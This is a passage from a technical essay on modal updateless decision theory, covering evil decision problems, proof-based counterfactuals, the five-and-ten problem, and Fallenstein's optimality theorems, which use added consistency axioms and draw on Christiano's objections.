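while an agent that always takes both boxes averages $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The rival is ahead by $1,000 × p. The gap closes only at p = 0, where the TDT agent always takes both boxes and everyone gets $1,000. At p = 1 it gets $1,000,000 and loses to the rival by $1,000. An agent that wants money should choose p = 1 and accept being outperformed. The commenter on Fallenstein's post, who had wondered whether the problem needed a sudden jump in the universe's response, dropped the question after noticing a case like this.

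Problem 2 doesn't have to name a theory either. In a follow-up, drnickbone has Omega simulate agents from its best projections of the future, in proportion to their numbers, and put the money in the box they are least likely to take. If one theory becomes dominant, its followers will do badly.

### The same agent acting otherwise

The other way to defend T is to accept the payoffs but deny that T chose badly. In a 2015 post on "playing chicken with the universe", Fallenstein distinguishes two questions about an agent that did poorly: what would happen if a different agent took its place (a physical counterfactual), and what would have happened if this same agent had acted differently (a logical counterfactual).

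T fails on its evil problem by the physical standard, since a constant theory in its place would get the best outcome, but it loses nothing by the logical standard. If T had returned another action, the predictor's calculation of T's action would also have changed, and T would still have got outcome 2.

The difficulty is defining a logical counterfactual. T is deterministic, so supposing that it returns a different action on the same problem contradicts a mathematical fact. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions counterpossibles. They argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs an account of them, and discuss two attempts, one based on graphical models and the other on proof search.

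The proof-based approach reads "action i would lead to outcome j" as "PA proves Aᵢ→Uⱼ". This gives the expected answer for modal UDT on its evil problem, where PA proves both A₁→U₂ and A₂→U₂. The agent takes action 1 at some levels and action 2 at another, so PA refutes neither action and neither implication is vacuously true.

But the same approach can go badly wrong, as Fallenstein shows in the same post with a version of the five-and-ten problem, a puzzle about agents that reject the larger of two payoffs because of what they can prove about themselves. There are two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always leads to outcome 2. Action 1 leads to outcome 1, the best, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to outcome 3, the worst:

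P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁

P₂(a) = a₂

P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

PA proves only truths, so if an agent takes action 1, PA never proves that it doesn't. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome, but modal UDT takes action 2.

At level 0 the agent's first check succeeds and it takes action 1, but □¬A₁ is also true there, so the outcome is the worst one, U₃. At level 1 the check for A₁→U₁ fails because action 1 led to U₃ at level 0, while the check for A₂→U₁ succeeds because the agent did not take action 2 there, so it now takes action 2. From level 2 on, only the check for A₂→U₂ succeeds, and the agent takes action 2 again. Since the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where the outcome is U₃, A₁→U₃ is true at every level and PA proves it. The proof-based counterfactual is therefore that action 1 would lead to the worst outcome.

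An agent plays chicken if it takes any action it can prove it will not take, so that no such proof can exist. Modal UDT has no separate step for this, but its proof search has much the same effect. If PA proved ¬A₁, it would also prove A₁→U₁, and the agent would take action 1. As a result, the agent judges action 1 only by levels at which a proof that it will not take action 1 supposedly exists.

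Fallenstein suspected, without checking, that this problem is not provably extensional. The suspicion is correct, as the theories "always take action 1" and "take action 1 only if PA is consistent" again show. Both take action 1 at level 1, but only the second gets the worst outcome, because it took action 2 at level 0. The fairness condition fails at level 1, so PA can't prove it.

Fallenstein worries most that the proof-based counterfactuals give no sign of the error. In a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, PA proves no outcome for either action, which is at least a warning that modal UDT may do badly. In the five-and-ten problem, however, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, and judged by those outcomes, modal UDT has chosen correctly.

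## In what sense a decision theory can still be optimal

Modal UDT loses on its evil problem because it would have to go beyond PA to find out which action wins. The day after posting the impossibility proof, Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent can get.

### Modal UDT with an extra axiom

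Let φ be a formula without variables, such as ¬□⊥, and let PA+φ be PA with φ as an additional axiom. Modal UDT with φ works like this:

1. Start with outcome 1, the best, and go through the actions in order. If PA+φ proves that taking action i leads to outcome 1, take action i and stop.
2. Do the same for outcome 2, then outcome 3, and so on down to the worst.
3. If none of these searches finds a proof, take action 1.

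GL has a box for PA but none for PA+φ. It doesn't need one, because PA+φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ→ψ (logicians call this the deduction theorem). The formula □(φ→ψ) therefore means "PA+φ proves ψ", and the check for action i and outcome j is

□(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)).

The agent takes action i if one of the checks for action i succeeds and every earlier check fails. It also takes action 1 if all the checks fail. This rule mentions the agent's own action as well as the outcomes, but only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem turns it into a modal decision theory.

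Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, write the same search as a program that uses only PA. The program chooses among policies, which are rules for what to do given each possible observation. It needs a halting oracle, which they accept because they want to define the best choice, not give a practical algorithm. They point out that the program can find the best policy only if a proof exists. PA may be too weak for such a proof when other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

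### The optimality theorem

Let χ(i) be the list of action formulas for the theory "always take action i", with ⊤ in place i and ⊥ everywhere else. For a provably extensional problem P, exactly one of the formulas P₁(χ(i)), …, Pₙ(χ(i)) is true, and we call it Oᵢ. It gives the outcome of action i, and by extensionality every agent that takes action i gets that outcome. Let k be the best outcome that any action leads to, so that no agent can do better than k, and let h be the first action that leads to k.

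Fallenstein takes φ to be the complete list of true outcomes:

φ = O₁ ∧ O₂ ∧ … ∧ Oₘ.

The first half of the proof shows that PA+φ proves Aₕ→Uₖ, so the search stops at this pair if it hasn't stopped already. The argument is carried out inside PA+φ. If the agent takes action h, its list of actions agrees with χ(h), so by extensionality P(A) agrees with P(χ(h)). By φ, the outcome for χ(h) is k, so the agent gets k. Extensionality has to be provable here because the proof the agent is looking for uses it.

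The second half shows that no earlier check succeeds. Suppose one does, and let the first such check be for action i and outcome j. The agent then takes action i. PA proves only truths and φ is true, so Aᵢ→Uⱼ is true, and the agent gets outcome j. Since this check comes before the one for h and k, either j is better than k, which no agent can achieve, or j equals k and action i comes before h, although h was the first action that leads to k. Both cases are contradictions, so the agent takes action h and gets outcome k.

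The second half would fail if φ were false. If the axiom is ⊥, for instance, everything is provable, so the first check succeeds and the agent takes action 1 on every problem.

It also matters that the agent acts on its own search. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the search to advise a different agent that always chooses Low from the options High, Med and Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this agent doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that choosing Med would lead to 3, and the search may recommend Med. This can't happen when modal UDT searches for itself, because acting on such a proof would make the proof's conclusion false.

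### Rivals whose results are provable

An axiom that lists the outcome of every action seems close to giving away the answer. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the cooperation paper, suggested a stronger theorem in a comment, and Fallenstein proved it in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Let T be any modal decision theory and φ any true sentence. If PA+φ proves which action T takes on a provably extensional problem and which outcome T gets, then modal UDT with φ does at least as well as T on that problem.

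To see why, suppose PA+φ proves that T takes action i and gets outcome j. By extensionality, PA+φ also proves that any agent, including modal UDT, gets outcome j if it takes action i. The check for this pair therefore succeeds, so the search stops at this pair or an earlier one. Since the axioms are true, modal UDT gets the outcome in the pair where the search stops, which is at least as good as j.

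This result doesn't require modal UDT to refer to T, so with a single φ it matches every decision theory whose action and outcome PA+φ can prove. The earlier theorem also follows, with a shorter axiom. If T is "always take action h", PA already proves what T does, so φ only has to state the outcome of h.

As Fallenstein notes in *Third-person counterfactuals*, the standard of success here is the physical one, based on what a different agent would have got. On a fair problem, modal UDT would get the same result as the other agent if it took the same action.

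### Why a consistency axiom is enough

Fallenstein and Herreshoff noticed that φ need not contain any information about the problem. The formula □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. Adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ to PA removes levels 0 to n−1, and for any given formula without variables, the resulting theory proves or refutes it if n is large enough. A decision problem has only finitely many formulas of the form Pⱼ(χ(i)), so a single n is enough for all of them. PA+¬□ⁿ⊥ then proves the list of outcomes that Fallenstein had used as an axiom.

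The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true for every n, because PA proves only truths. How large n has to be depends on the fair problem. In Newcomb's problem the formulas contain no boxes, so n can be 0 and PA alone is enough. An evil problem contains a prediction of its victim's action, and n may have to be as large as the number of boxes in the equation for that action.

Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for a version of modal UDT that plays chicken as a separate step before it looks at outcomes.

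### The worked example with a stronger axiom

The victim in the earlier example was modal UDT with PA alone, which takes action 1 from level 2 on. The axiom ¬□□⊥ means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. It rules out the levels below 2, so PA+¬□□⊥ proves that the victim takes action 1.

The table gives the action taken at each level by the original victim and by modal UDT with ¬□□⊥.

| Agent and problem | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
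|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA alone, on its own evil problem | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With ¬□□⊥, on the same problem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| With ¬□□⊥, on its own evil problem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, a check succeeds at a given level if its implication holds at every lower level from 2 upwards. Levels 0, 1 and 2 have no such levels below them, so the first check succeeds and the agent takes action 1. The victim also takes action 1 at level 2, so the agent gets outcome 2 there, and the check for A₁→U₁ fails from level 3 on. The check for A₂→U₁ succeeds, because the victim takes action 1 at every level from 2 upwards. The stronger agent therefore takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

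Being able to prove what the victim does is sufficient to win, but not necessary. The weaker axiom ¬□⊥ leaves the victim's action undecided, yet modal UDT with ¬□⊥ also wins. It takes action 1 up to level 2 and action 2 from level 3 on, so PA+¬□⊥ proves A₂→U₁, which holds at every level from 1 up.

The third row shows the stronger agent on its own evil problem, where it always gets outcome 2. As before, the first two checks amount to searches for proofs that the agent does not take action 1 and that it does not take action 2. The row matches the one above it up to level 3. At level 4 the second check fails too, because the agent took action 2 at level 3. The agent then looks for the second-best outcome and takes action 1, so it does worse than "always take action 2".

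The old and new evil problems have the same true payoffs, with action 2 leading to the best outcome and action 1 to the second best. Yet the stronger agent wins on the old problem and loses on the new one. Fallenstein observes that the true outcome of each action is not all that matters about a fair problem, because those outcomes can be hard to determine. In the new problem, they depend on a prediction that settles only at level 4.

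Adding two more boxes to the axiom is enough to win on the new problem, but the resulting theory has its own evil problem. In general, modal UDT with ¬□ⁿ⊥ takes action 1 on its own evil problem up to level n, action 2 at level n+1, and action 1 at every later level.

### The order of the quantifiers

The positive and negative theorems are compatible because the positive one allows φ to depend on the problem. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true φ with which modal UDT is optimal. But no single φ makes modal UDT optimal on all of these problems, since each choice of φ gives a particular modal decision theory, and that theory has an evil problem.

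One consistency axiom can cover any finite list of fair problems, because the largest n that any of them requires is enough for all. By the same proof, an agent that searched for proofs in a system with all the axioms ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on would be optimal on every provably extensional modal problem. But no formula of GL expresses "provable from some axiom in this infinite list", so the agent would not be a modal decision theory. It would also have its own evil problem, which would not be a modal decision problem either because it would refer to the stronger system.

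The agent could also strengthen its axioms as it goes. In a comment collected in *All of Benya_Fallenstein's Comments + Replies*, Fallenstein suggests a version of modal UDT that starts with PA, moves to PA+1 (PA with the axiom that PA is consistent) if the consequences of its actions remain ambiguous, and continues up to some finite limit. "Escalating" modal UDT, a related design, uses a stronger system for each successive search, so it can prove in later searches that earlier ones failed. It still makes a fixed, finite number of searches, so it too has an evil problem.

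*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that escalating modal UDT can also lose on problems that are not fair. In its example, the predictor uses a stronger system than any of the agent's searches. One action always yields 5, and the other yields 10 or 0, depending on what the predictor proves about the agent. To prove that the second action yields 10, the agent would have to prove that the predictor's system is consistent, which it can't do. It therefore takes the first action and gets 5, while an agent that always takes the second gets 10. The optimality theorem doesn't cover this case or LaVictoire's pair of universes.

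### Does the rival win by thinking longer?

The replies to Benya_Fallenstein show that Christiano was also the commenter who had suggested randomising. Fallenstein answered him with drnickbone's numbered-boxes problem, which Christiano called a computational trick. To pick the right box, a CDT agent must work out what the UDT agent will do, so it has to think strictly longer than the UDT agent. Christiano found it unsurprising that the CDT agent then does better, since UDT with ten years to think can't be expected to match CDT with eleven.

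Christiano proposed a weaker standard, under which UDT only has to do as well as a rival when it is told the rival's decision. If someone tells the UDT agent which box the CDT agent takes, it can take the same box and win the same prize. He concluded that the CDT agent knows something the UDT agent doesn't, but is no wiser.

His stronger optimality theorem formalizes a similar standard, with φ supplying the information about the rival. Time doesn't matter in the modal version because every agent has a halting oracle, so an agent with stronger axioms takes the place of one that thinks longer.

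Rival theories that always take the same action don't fit this account well. "Always take action 2" wins on the evil problem of modal UDT with ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n, yet it does no reasoning. One can reply that somebody had to choose it over "always take action 1", and that knowing which of the two wins requires a proof beyond modal UDT's axioms. But with two actions, a coin toss would pick the winner half the time. With ten actions, nine get the best outcome in Fallenstein's evil problem, so a constant theory chosen at random beats modal UDT nine times out of ten. The reply is stronger for drnickbone's boxes, where only one of the ten holds the money.

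Christiano still seems right that the winner, "always take action 2", is no wiser than modal UDT. It loses on its own evil problem, where action 1 is better, and modal UDT gets the best outcome there with PA alone. The constant theory beats modal UDT only on problems where its fixed action happens to be better than the one modal UDT takes.

More thinking can even be a handicap. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's game, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human can't predict the agent but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

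Christiano's weaker standard also has a counterexample, which he described himself. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the chance that box B holds $1,000,000 equals the probability that a UDT agent takes one box after being told that the CDT agent takes both. The information doesn't help the UDT agent because, as in Problem 1, it can't take both boxes without emptying box B. It therefore takes one and gets $1,000 less than the CDT agent.

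Likewise, in the modal setting, giving modal UDT information about a rival means adding an axiom, which makes it a different theory with a different evil problem. The information helps only if the predictor keeps simulating the original agent, which lacks the axiom.

Thinking time would be a real quantity in a theorem about agents that search only for proofs up to some maximum length. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved an optimality result of this kind in 2014, during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI, and the modal theorem is adapted from it. Fallenstein called the bounded version more complicated and planned to post it later, but it does not appear to have been published.
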